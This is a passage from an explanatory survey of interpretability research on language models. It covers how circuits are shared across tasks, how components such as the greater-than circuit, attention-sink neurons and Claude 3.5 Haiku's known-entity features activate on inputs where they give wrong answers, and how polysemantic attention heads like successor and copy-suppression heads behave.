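An overlap of 78% sounds high, but the figure needs a baseline. Two sets of heads drawn at random from a model will share some heads, and the expected number is

expected overlap = |A| × |B| / N,

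where |A| and |B| are the sizes of the sets and N is the number of heads in the model. In GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads, the IOI circuit contains 29 and the Colored Objects circuit 28. Chance would give 29 × 28 / 384 ≈ 2.1 shared heads, far fewer than 25.

But Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because it seemed to need the same strategy as IOI, picking one item from a list. They found much less overlap with other tasks. Three of the 18 components that GPT-2 medium uses to complete a date range with a later year were in the IOI circuit, as were four of the 16 that it uses to name a country's capital. All four were mover heads.

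The amount of overlap also depends on how it is measured. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Merullo and colleagues' 78% is an IoU. Some researchers instead divide by the size of the smaller circuit, which gives the intersection over minimum (IoM). If a circuit of 10 heads lies entirely inside a circuit of 40, the IoU is 0.25 and the IoM is 1.

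How much reuse a study finds also depends on the size of the components it compares. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared six task circuits in Llama-3.2 3B and found 17 components that were in all of them, 14 of which were whole MLP layers. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can share a layer even if they use different neurons in it.

Counting only the top-ranked heads can miss reuse. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task in larger models, and found five in common in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL, four movers and one negative mover, did the same job on Colored Objects, though they weren't in the top ten for that task. These counts therefore don't show that larger models reuse less. Anthropic reports that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion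 of its features (parts that researchers extract from its activations) between languages as a smaller model does.

### Can one task's circuit do another task?

A more direct test is to run the circuit for one task on another task. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, did this with a transformer of about 58 million weights that they trained on ten string-editing operations. They found a circuit for each operation by learning which individual activations they could replace with averages while keeping the model's output the same. The circuits kept between 13% and 39% of the activations.

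For each of six pairs of operations, the table gives the IoU, the IoU expected for random sets of the same sizes (calculated from the sizes Mondorf and colleagues report), and the accuracy of each circuit on the other's task. "Echo" repeats the last symbol, "swap" exchanges the first and last, and "shift" moves the first to the end. "Append" and "prepend" join two strings in opposite orders.

| Circuits A and B | IoU | IoU by chance | A on B's task | B on A's task |
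|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat, copy | 0.27 | 0.09 | 90% | 0% |
| Echo, copy | 0.39 | 0.07 | 83% | 0% |
| Swap, copy | 0.37 | 0.08 | 65% | 16% |
| Swap, reverse | 0.42 | 0.09 | 27% | 1% |
| Reverse, shift | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0% | 0% |
| Prepend, append | 0.46 | 0.22 | 64% | 0% |

Every pair of circuits overlaps more than expected by chance, but the amount of overlap is a poor predictor of whether they can do each other's tasks. The repeat circuit copies strings with 90% accuracy even though the repeat and copy circuits have the lowest IoU in the table, while the reverse and shift circuits overlap more and cannot do each other's tasks. IoU is also symmetric, but when one circuit can do another's task, the reverse is usually not true.

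Mondorf and colleagues also measured cross-task faithfulness, here the similarity between the output probabilities of the circuit and the full model, where 1 is a perfect match. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on the swap task. This score is misleadingly high because swapping ABCD gives DBCA, which has the same middle letters as a plain copy. Where the two answers differ, the circuit kept copying, and its faithfulness was 0.01.

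The averages may partly explain this. When Mondorf and colleagues applied a circuit to a new task, they kept the averages from its original task. Every prompt for the copy circuit contained the instruction to copy, so the averages could still have carried that instruction. A circuit's failure on a second task therefore doesn't prove that its components are useless for that task.

The researchers also combined pairs of circuits by keeping every activation in either one. On echo, the repeat circuit alone had 6% accuracy and the reverse circuit 0%, but together they reached 78%. The swap and reverse circuits together reached 33% on shift, compared with 7% and 0% separately. The combinations lost some of the original circuits' abilities. The reverse circuit alone had 96% accuracy on reversing, but only 10% when combined with the repeat circuit.

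Mondorf and colleagues see some modularity in this, but the circuits don't combine the way their operations would, since repeating a string and then reversing it doesn't produce an echo. They suggest that the union shifts the model's activations towards a state already associated with another task. The full model echoes strings almost perfectly, so the union may also work because it restores some of the components needed for echoing.

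### Arithmetic in symbols, words and code

Llama-3 8B correctly solves 97% of multiplication problems written as Python code, 75% of those written in symbols and 65% of word problems. It could be using different neurons for each format, or the same neurons could be receiving worse input in some formats, as the S-inhibition heads do in Colored Objects. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested these two explanations in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*

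The researchers ranked the MLP neurons in the later half of the model by the effect of patching them at the last position, separately for each of three formats, then kept those that ranked highly in all three. For addition, this gave 784 neurons. Chance can't account for that many, since three random lists of 200 from each layer's 14,336 neurons would share fewer than one neuron on average across 16 layers. Removing the shared neurons quickly degraded the model's arithmetic, while removing equally many random ones had little effect. The model also did almost as well as before on addition and subtraction when the researchers replaced all the other late MLP neurons with averages and left the attention heads and earlier layers intact.

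Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the addition and subtraction errors and 80–85% of the multiplication errors, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that failures come mostly from the state of a shared circuit rather than the use of a different one.

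That conclusion is slightly stronger than the experiment supports. By layer 19, a simple linear classifier can usually read the answer from the residual stream, so many of the copied activations may already contain it. The experiment shows that the rest of the model can use these activations in either format, but not that the neurons would have computed the answer if they had received better input.

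Naganna and colleagues also checked whether each neuron had the same function in every format. Earlier work had found that arithmetic neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result in a certain range or with a certain remainder. The shared neurons had exactly the same pattern types in all three formats in 54% of cases for addition and 20–25% for the other operations, compared with about 5% or fewer for randomly shuffled labels. The agreement is above chance, but a neuron's membership in the shared circuit is more stable across formats than the description of what it responds to.

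Reuse can extend to text that doesn't look like arithmetic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A published review of the paper describes one that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, as in 36 + 59, and that promotes answers ending in 5. The same feature is active when the model works out the year of a citation or fills in a value in a spreadsheet. For example, if a journal has published one volume a year since 1960, finding the year of volume 36 can involve the sum 1959 + 36 = 1995. The label "adds numbers in arithmetic problems" would therefore be too narrow for this feature.

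### Are language and arithmetic separate?

Arithmetic written in words is also language, so its circuit might overlap with the circuits for grammar. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared the circuits for ten tasks in five models. They defined each task's circuit as the 2.5% of edges that EAP-IG rated most important. To test a circuit on a second task, they ran the second task's prompts and replaced the values on all edges outside the circuit with values from corrupted prompts for that same task, so only the list of edges came from the first task. They measured faithfulness, with the corrupted prompt as the baseline.

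These are some of the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Task the circuit came from | Score on arithmetic in digits | Score on subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 0.60 | −0.01 |
| Arithmetic in words | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out an expression | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Finding the first step in an expression | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 1.13 |

The circuit for arithmetic in words did as well on digits as the digits circuit did, so the format makes little difference here either. Neither circuit worked for subject–verb agreement. The agreement circuit, however, recovered 0.24 of the arithmetic effect, and the three other language circuits recovered between 0.20 and 0.29. A few edges that many tasks need could explain this partial recovery. Kisako and colleagues suggest something similar for tasks whose circuits share few edges but still transfer, and warn that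 low overlap doesn't imply independent mechanisms.

They also gave the models two tasks that should have favoured sharing because both depend on nested structure. One was to find which part of an expression such as 6 + 2 * 5 to calculate first, and the other was to find the main word in the innermost phrase of a short sentence. In Qwen3-8B, each task's circuit scored below 0.2 on the other task. Kisako and colleagues tentatively conclude that there is no clear evidence of a shared circuit for language and arithmetic. The circuit for finding the first step did no better on arithmetic than the agreement circuit did, which suggests the model may not calculate in the order people learn at school.

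### From symbols to sentences

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) examines whether attention heads found on highly artificial prompts matter for ordinary sentences. The prompts contained long strings of the letters B and C and ended with a choice between two answer words, neither of which was correct. Changing the numbers of Bs and Cs changed Pythia-410M's preference for one word over the other. The researchers selected eight heads that carried this effect when the answers were "yes" and "no".

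They then gave the model 16 short reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and asked whether more of them supported one state than the other. The model was right 77.2% of the time. Removing the eight heads lowered its accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points, and removing eight heads selected using the reports lowered it by 15.2 points.

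The heads may help to weigh evidence in both tasks, or they may just help to produce "yes" and "no". Li, Khargonekar and Shen say their results can't distinguish between these explanations. Their tests with other answer words suggest that the choice of words matters. Heads selected with "various" and "successful" as the answers accounted for 77% of the effect when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when the answers were "cat" and "dog". Heads selected for "cat" and "dog" accounted for 64%. In a wider scan of 1,024 combinations of answer words and letter orders, a fixed set of heads met the researchers' standard for strong reuse in only 6%.

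### The same head in a different job

A shared head can behave differently in two tasks even though its weights are the same, so counting shared heads doesn't show whether they do the same thing in both. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. The head may respond to different facts, or its output may affect later components differently. GPT-2 medium has an example of each. The S-inhibition heads attend selectively to the repeated name in IOI but spread their attention over the colours in Colored Objects. The duplicate-token heads detect a repetition in both tasks, but their signal directs the mover heads away from a word in IOI and towards a word in Colored Objects.

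Changing only the wording of a task seems to affect attention heads less than changing the task itself. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) studied a group of heads specific to the type of task. On average, 73% of a task's heads were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or examples. When different tasks used the same head, its output often differed between them.

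Two sets of heads can overlap well above chance without having the same effect. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of heads whose removal produces impairments modelled on Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia, two language disorders in people. Over 13 comparisons, the sets for the two disorders shared 517 heads, compared with 165 expected by chance. Sets found on different tasks also shared heads, but removing a set found on one task rarely produced the intended impairment on the other.

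Different heads can also do the same job. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) compared how models record which object is in which box when the prompt states the contents and when it says someone puts an object in. In one group of heads, very few were the same in both cases, and they acted at different positions in the text. Yet patching this group's activations from one case into the other transferred the right objects more reliably than patching any other group's.

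## Can a component run its usual operation where it gives the wrong answer?

Inappropriate activation occurs when a component performs its usual operation on an input where that operation gives a wrong result. For example, a circuit that makes later years more likely can do so in a sentence that calls for an earlier one. This differs from having several functions, because the component performs the same operation whether or not the result is right. Some components respond strongly to inputs where their operation gives a wrong result, but the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 medium do little harm on Colored Objects.

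### Later years in GPT-2 small

The prompts about the length of a war that served as a test for ACDC come from an earlier study by Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. They gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model reads 1732 as two tokens, "17" and "32", so the next token should be a two-digit number above 32. The researchers scored the model by

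probability difference = P(numbers above the start year) − P(all other two-digit numbers),

which ranges from −1 to 1. Over 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged 0.817, and its most likely next token was always a valid year.

Hanna and colleagues used path patching to find the components responsible, with corrupted prompts whose start year ended in "01". Seven attention heads in the middle and later layers attend to the start year and copy its last two digits to the end of the sentence. The last four MLP layers, 8 to 11, use this information. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of the numbers above the start year, MLP 11 raises roughly the next 50, and MLP 8 affects the output mainly through the other three.

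No single neuron can compute "greater than", because the fixed vector it adds favours the same years whatever the start year is. But the ten most important neurons in MLP 10 roughly compute it when their outputs are added together.

The model still scored 0.727 when everything outside the circuit received the corrupted prompts, but its score fell to −0.366 when only the circuit received them.

Hanna and colleagues then tried other prompts that end with half a number. The table uses 32 as an example of the last two digits. The final column shows how much of GPT-2's behaviour remained when only the original circuit received the real prompt.

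| Prompt | Sensible answer | GPT-2 small's answer | Original circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17 | Above 32 | Above 32 | 98.8% |
| A price range from 1732 to 17 | Above 32 | Above 32 | 88.9% |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17 | Above 32 | Above 32 | 67.8% |
| The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17 | Below 32 | Above 32 | Over 90% |
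| The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7 | Below 32 | Above 32 | Over 90% |
| 1732 is smaller than 17 | Above 32 | 32 | Other components |
| 1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 1632, 16 | Below 32 | Spread around 32 | Other components |

For the rising list of numbers, the network uses the whole circuit plus one more MLP layer and two more attention heads. Adding these raised the recovery to 90.3%.

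The two war prompts that call for a smaller number show inappropriate activation. The same circuit appears to be responsible, because the answers are similar, path patching identified nearly the same components as before, and the original circuit alone reproduced most of the wrong behaviour. Patching the circuit's components with activations from corrupted prompts also improved the answers, whereas it makes them worse on the original task. The circuit itself therefore pushes the model towards the wrong years.

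What triggers the circuit is less clear. In the table, it runs whether "started" comes before or after "ended". It also runs on random lists of four-digit numbers that share their first two digits. GPT-2 usually continues a short list of this kind with a number larger than the last one, but this tendency fades as the list grows and disappears at about 20 numbers. The circuit does not run on "1732 is smaller than 17", where it would have given a valid answer. The trigger is therefore neither the need for a larger number nor simply the presence of a half-finished one. Hanna and colleagues leave open why the circuit activates in the wrong places.

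Activating the circuit on a narrower range of prompts would not alone have given GPT-2 the right answers. The model also fails on the falling list, where the circuit is not involved, so it may have no component that handles "less than". Hanna and colleagues suspect that the circuit is between memorisation and a general method for working with numbers, and that the MLPs might just look up which years follow a given one.

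### Attention sinks and repeated words

In many language models, when an attention head has no relevant token to attend to, it puts much of its weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Sinks seem to help models write fluently, because a head can attend to them without adding much to the residual stream.

In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced how Llama-2 7B produces a sink. In the first attention layer, a token's query matches its own key poorly, so the heads attend mostly to other tokens. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its attention weight all falls on itself. The heads' output at that position therefore contains only the token's own value vector, while at later positions it is a mixture of value vectors. Two neurons in the next layer's MLP respond to this difference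 by adding a very large vector to the residual stream at the first token, and heads in later layers attend strongly to the enlarged state.

The mark identifies an unmixed value vector, which on ordinary text is almost the same as identifying the first position. The two come apart when a text repeats one token many times. All the copies have the same value vector, and averaging identical vectors gives the same vector again. If a head puts a share p of its attention on the text before the repetitions, its output at the last copy is

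output = p · (average value of the earlier text) + (1 − p) · (value of the repeated token).

The earlier text has a fixed length while the number of copies grows, so p shrinks towards zero. The output then approaches what the head would produce if the repeated token stood alone at the start of a text.

Yona and colleagues prove a version of this for the whole transformer. As the number of copies of a token goes to infinity, the model's representation of the last copy converges to its representation of that token alone. The proof requires position information to be bounded and to enter only through the queries and keys. Both conditions hold for rotary position embedding (RoPE), a common method that rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. All the models in the study use RoPE.

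The theorem describes a limit, so Yona and colleagues also tested real models. In Llama-2, the residual stream at the repeated tokens grew until it was about as large as at the first token. Setting the two neurons to zero greatly reduced its size in both places. The normal sink mechanism therefore also enlarges the residual stream at the repeated tokens, and later heads give those tokens the attention that usually goes to the first one. Yona and colleagues found neurons with the same role in Llama-1, Llama-3 and Mistral. A model that is supposed to keep repeating a word drifts into unrelated text, which sometimes resembles its training data. They do not know how sinks lead to this resemblance.

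The correction leaves the operation unchanged but limits where it can run. While the model processes a prompt, the correction records one sink neuron's activation at the second token, where it is normally low, and uses that value at every later position. It also prevents new sinks while the model writes its answer. As a result, only the first token can become a sink through this neuron. In examples from Llama models, the corrected models kept repeating the word.

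Any losses on five standard benchmarks were small. Llama-2's scores changed by less than one percentage point, and most rose slightly. Mistral's scores fell on all five, by between 0.48 and 1.11 points, and Llama-1 lost 1.83 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

The explanation is also incomplete, because Yona and colleagues found the first-layer behaviour described above only in Llama-2, and even in that model some repeated tokens do not become sinks.

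### What else can create a sink?

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) later tested the idea of an unmixed value vector more directly in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*. They forced the 16th token of ordinary text to attend only to itself, as the first token must, and measured the share of the model's heads whose average attention to that token exceeded 0.3. That share rose from 0.7% to 84% in Llama-2 7B. It also rose in the four other models they tested, though only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B.

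Forcing self-attention in the first few layers alone produced at least 90% of this effect, while forcing it in the middle or late layers did almost nothing. Changing the position encoded in the first token's key had little effect on sinks. These results support the account that an early layer marks a token based on what the token attends to, regardless of its position in the text.

A sink can also form without an unmixed value vector. Many models place a special beginning-of-text token before the prompt. When Kiya and colleagues moved this token to the 16th position, it became a sink there, and the ordinary token that was now first was usually a sink too.

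In their experiments with texts made of a single repeated token, Llama-3.2 3B produced very large activations at every position, as expected. But its attention was spread over the copies, and the share of heads with a sink at the first position was zero in all five models. A token with very large activations seems to attract attention by standing out from the others, which it can't do when they all have large activations.

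When the researchers inserted one different token near the beginning, the sinks returned. They appeared at the first token or at the identical tokens before the inserted one, and weakened after it. The mechanism implies this, because the tokens after the insertion can mix with a different token. The pattern was clear in three of the five models and weaker or less consistent in Mistral 7B and Pythia-1b. These results do not contradict the convergence result, which concerns much longer runs than the 64-token texts in this experiment. But Kiya and colleagues did not measure what the models wrote, so their results support the first part of the explanation, that repetition enlarges activations, better than the second, that the enlarged activations cause the models to fail at repetition.

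### Familiar names and invented answers

Claude 3.5 Haiku has a mechanism that helps determine whether it answers or declines a question about a person. Lindsey and colleagues studied it by asking which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model has no information about this name. As an assistant, Haiku apologised and said it could find no record of such a sports figure. Without the chat format, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". A model trained to predict text would be expected to guess a plausible sport, and Haiku's later training as an assistant had made such guesses less likely.

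The researchers traced the refusal to a group of features labelled "can't answer". Prompts in the chat format activate these features by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. A third group, labelled "known answer" and "known entity", suppresses both of the other groups. When the question is about Michael Jordan, the third group is active, the "can't answer" features are weak or inactive, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

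Changing the features had roughly the expected effects. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they inhibited those features in the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes gave answers like "Hypothetical", which suggested uncertainty.

The mechanism fails when a name is familiar enough to suppress refusal but the model can't give a correct answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and were suppressing the refusal features. When the researchers strongly inhibited these active "known" features, Haiku eventually declined to answer. The same question about Josh Batson,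 a less famous researcher, activated none of them, and Haiku's response was that it couldn't confidently name a paper.

The features suppress refusal in the questions about both Jordan and Karpathy. This is useful when the model has the answer as well as recognising the name. When it only recognises the name, it still gives an answer, which is a plausible title from the right field.

The evidence for this circuit is weaker than for the later-years circuit. The features come from a separate network that Lindsey and colleagues trained to imitate parts of Haiku, and the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Activating the "unknown name" features in the question about Jordan did not make Haiku refuse, although their account suggests it might. Many interventions had an effect only when they were far stronger than the features' natural activity.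 Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### Do other models fail in the same way?

Invented answers are common well beyond questions about famous people. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked at ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights and gave them answerable and unanswerable questions from three benchmarks. They compared the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer with the highest among tokens that begin a phrase like "I don't know":

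margin = best answering logit − best abstaining logit.

A positive margin means the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign matched what the models did in 97.6% of cases. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models contained some information about which questions were unanswerable. It was still zero or positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

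Nguyen and colleagues then searched for the heads and MLP layers that affect the margin most. They typically found that earlier components make answering more likely and later ones make it less likely, though the later effect is often too weak to change the outcome. In Haiku, by contrast, refusal is the default and recognizing a name suppresses it. The two accounts may describe different parts of a similar process, or the models may actually differ.

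The late components' low strength may not fully explain their failure either. Amplifying them up to a thousandfold left the rate of unsupported answers largely unchanged. However, Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the activations of all these components, and it decided when to answer 12.2 percentage points more accurately than the model's own margin did. The components therefore contain useful information that the model loses when it adds up their contributions.

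A signal inside a model can have the opposite effect to the one its label suggests. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) examined a direction in a model's activations that perfectly separated invented names from real ones. When the model was asked questions such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is, the component of the activations along this direction lowered the logits of words that begin a refusal. A label such as "unknown name" is therefore not enough to predict that the model will decline to answer.

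### Why are the triggers too broad?

The later-years circuit, the sink neurons and the "known answer" features all perform a fairly stable operation, and each can run in a situation where the operation does harm. One can describe a component of this kind as

contribution = trigger(input) × operation(input),

where the trigger is near zero when the component is inactive. Training constrains this product only on the training data, so a trigger can respond to something that usually accompanies the right situation, such as an unmixed value vector in place of the first position.

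Training is less likely to correct such a trigger if it rarely causes errors. Suppose a false activation adds 3 to the loss on one token in ten million. Removing the error would lower the average loss by 0.0000003, and most training batches would contain no example of it. Long runs of a single word are rare in ordinary text, and sentences that give a war's end before its start presumably are too.

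Rarity is a less convincing explanation for the familiar-name circuit. People often ask about obscure details of well-known lives, and developers would have good reason to include such questions in training. The model may instead lack a reliable signal of whether it can answer a particular question, leaving familiarity with the name as the best substitute. None of these studies compared models trained on different data, which would directly test either explanation.

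The word "trigger" also suggests that a component is either on or off, which is truer of some components than others. The "known answer" features were only weakly active for Karpathy, and whether Haiku refused depended on how strongly several groups of features promoted or suppressed the response. In the later-years circuit, the lack of a "less than" operation may contribute to the wrong answers as much as the circuit's breadth does.

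### Could anyone have predicted these failures?

Someone who knew what the later-years circuit does could have predicted that GPT-2 would favour numbers above 32 if the circuit ran on "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17". But Hanna and colleagues found out whether it would run by trying prompts, and the description of the MLPs does not explain why "1732 is smaller than 17" should activate other components instead.

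The study of Haiku went a little further, because the researchers correctly predicted something about the model's internals. Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features in the question about Josh Batson, and the model invented a paper. They then suspected that the same features were active in the question about Karpathy, and found that they were. But they had already seen the model's wrong answer about Karpathy when they made this prediction.

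Attention sinks offer the best case for prediction, because researchers can describe the trigger in terms of the neurons' inputs. Even so, other researchers reported the repeated-word failure in 2023, before Yona and colleagues explained it. The explanation was more useful afterwards, because it implies that inserting a different token should confine the enlarged activations to the tokens before it. This happened in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen2-7B, but the prediction was much less accurate for Mistral 7B and Pythia-1b. Kiya and colleagues do not yet know why these two models' responses depend so much on which tokens the text contains.

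## Does a component do the same thing on all inputs?

The later-years circuit and the sink neurons each perform one operation, sometimes on inputs where it does harm. Other components seem to do unrelated things on different inputs. A component's weights stay the same, so in one sense it always computes the same function, but one short description of that function may not hold for all its inputs. Researchers call a component polysemantic if it needs several unrelated descriptions. Most attention heads seem to be polysemantic, but one of the best understood mainly does one thing.

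### A head that counts and abbreviates

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, describe heads that raise the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" or "second" after "first". They looked for these heads in the weights, using a version of the token-to-token table that shows what a head writes when it attends to a token. They tested eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months and letters. A head qualified if, for more than half of the tokens, it gave the correct next item a higher logit than any other item in the sequence. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion weights.

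The head therefore applies one operation to many kinds of sequence, and the researchers could partly explain how. In Pythia-1.4B, numbers with the same last digit tend to share a feature. When the researchers took the vector for "fifth", subtracted the feature for 5 and added the one for 7, the head favoured "eighth". Upward shifts like this worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months, but they did not work for days or letters.

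Gould and colleagues then examined the same head on 128 random passages from the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. At each position, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its average and checked whether the loss rose. Finding the next item in a sequence accounted for 38.2% of the head's reduction in loss. Most of the rest came from three other behaviours (completing acronyms, copying, and predicting an item beyond the next one in a sequence), but 28.7% fitted none of the four categories. In one acronym example, the head helped the model predict "MR" after "known as the Medical Research Council Technology (".

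Two of these behaviours may come from a single operation. The head's weights favour items after the successor over items before it, which could produce both "second" and "third" after "first". Acronyms are harder to explain this way, and a researcher who tested the head only on sequences would have missed them.

### An estimate for a whole model

To estimate how common this is, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer, using the outputs of its 12 heads joined into one long vector. Each feature is a direction in that vector, so it splits into 12 slices, one per head. A head's share of a feature is

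share = length of the head's slice / sum of the lengths of all 12 slices.

If one head's slice has length 3 and the lengths of the other 11 heads' slices add up to 1, that head's share is 0.75. For each head, the researchers took the ten features with the largest shares and read passages that activated them. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The other 130 heads, about 90% of the total, appeared to do at least two different tasks.

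This figure is a rough estimate that could be wrong in either direction. Ten related features don't prove that a head has only one function, because an eleventh might be unrelated. Kissane and colleagues note that they may have missed what a head's features had in common, or that the autoencoder may have learned misleading features. The count also ignores how much of a head's effect is on each task, so a head can count as polysemantic even if nearly all its effect is on one task.

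The researchers checked one head, 10.2, without the autoencoder. Its features suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and predicts the random-looking characters at the end of web links. They built a set of prompts for each task and removed the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Removing head 10.2 raised the loss most on both sets.

Attention heads with the same label can respond to different inputs. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. Kissane and colleagues took ordinary passages in which at least the last two tokens before the predicted one repeated an earlier sequence, then changed the text so that only the last token matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the position that induction would select fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. Someone who knew only that head 5.1 was labeled an induction head would therefore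 predict its behavior poorly when only one token matches.

Wang and colleagues concluded that the IOI circuit mainly passes on where the repeated name first appeared. Kissane and colleagues also corrected this conclusion, finding that the signal depends on whether that name came before or after "and" in "John and Mary". They replaced the outputs of the induction layers at the repeated name with outputs from prompts that had different names and extra text but the same order around "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, measured against removing those outputs entirely. When the replacement prompts differed only in having "alongside" instead of "and", 43% remained.

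### Patterns that come from the texts

Reading the passages that activate a component can also suggest a function it doesn't have. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an older language model that reads text in both directions, and found that a single neuron can appear to encode one simple concept when it actually encodes something far more complex.

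The same happened with weighted sums of activations, or directions in BERT's vectors, so a clear pattern in the passages that activate a neuron doesn't show that the neuron is special. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a small part of possible English. If sentences with similar vectors tend to have similar content, the sentences furthest along almost any direction will have something in common, but what they share will differ between datasets with different content.

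This makes it harder to tell how polysemantic a neuron is. A neuron can look simpler than it is when researchers study it on only one dataset, but if they use several, they may list several concepts for a neuron that measures one thing they have no word for.

### One head with one main job

Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, or L10H7, is one of the two negative name-movers in the IOI circuit. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, set out to describe what it does on all the text GPT-2 was trained to predict, using an open copy of that training data. Their description has three steps, which they illustrate with the phrase "All's fair in love and":

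1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, here "love".
2. L10H7 detects this prediction and attends to the earlier "love".
3. L10H7 lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

The 5% of predictions that the head affected most account for half of its total reduction in loss. In a sample of these predictions, 80% showed all three steps.

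McDougall and colleagues then tested steps 2 and 3 in the weights. For step 2, they gave the head a query made from a token's unembedding vector, which stands for a residual stream that predicts this token, and compared the query with the keys for the whole vocabulary. The best match was the same token in 95.72% of cases. For step 3, they calculated what the head would write if it attended to a single token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. Both tests use idealised inputs, and they acknowledge that the head's real queries contain more than a single prediction. On real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten whose logits it lowered most in 78.24% of cases.

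These percentages show that the head can suppress copied words, but they don't show how much of its work this accounts for. To measure that, the researchers removed everything else the head does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each of these they kept only the part that lowers the token's own logit. They replaced the rest of the output with averages. They then compared this restricted head with one whose whole direct contribution they had replaced with its average:

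effect explained = 1 − (change with the restricted head / change with the head removed).

The change is the average KL divergence from the original model's predictions. McDougall and colleagues found that the mechanism explained 76.9% of the head's effect. For example, if removing the head produced a change of 0.100, restricting it to the mechanism would produce a change of 0.0231. In the 1% of cases where removing the head mattered most, the mechanism explained 88.1%.

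The remaining 23.1% could come from other functions, or from copy suppression that the researchers' simplified version doesn't reproduce. The description also doesn't specify exactly when the head will suppress a word or by how much. Because 76.9% is an average over ordinary web text, the head could behave quite differently on types of input that are rare there without changing the figure much.

### Why the head looked harmful

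On IOI prompts, the name-movers copy "Mary", and L10H7 suppresses it as it would any other copied word. The copied word is always the right answer on these prompts, so suppressing it worsens the model's score. On ordinary text, copying is often a mistake. For example, in a passage about "easy-to-guess Adobe" passwords, GPT-2 wrongly favours a second "Adobe", and suppressing it lowers the loss.

The IOI results accurately measured the head's effect on that task but were misleading about its general usefulness, because the task contains no examples in which copying is wrong. The head is useful in those cases, which also explains how it could survive training despite consistently opposing the right answer on IOI prompts.

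Another narrow test, on repeated strings of random tokens, had led researchers to call the same behaviour "anti-induction". Anti-induction heads lower the logit of the token that an induction head would predict. McDougall and colleagues compared heads from several models and found that those with strong anti-induction also tended to suppress the copied name on IOI. In GPT-2 small, L10H7 scored highest on both. Lowering the right name and opposing repeated sequences are both consequences of copy suppression. Copy suppression is the better description because it refers to what the model is already predicting, which is part of the head's input but doesn't appear in the text. Someone who saw only the words that L10H7 suppresses, such as "Adobe" and "Beijing", might conclude that the head has many unrelated functions.

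(Copy suppression also helps to explain why removing a copying head can have a surprisingly small effect, since there is then less for L10H7 to suppress.)

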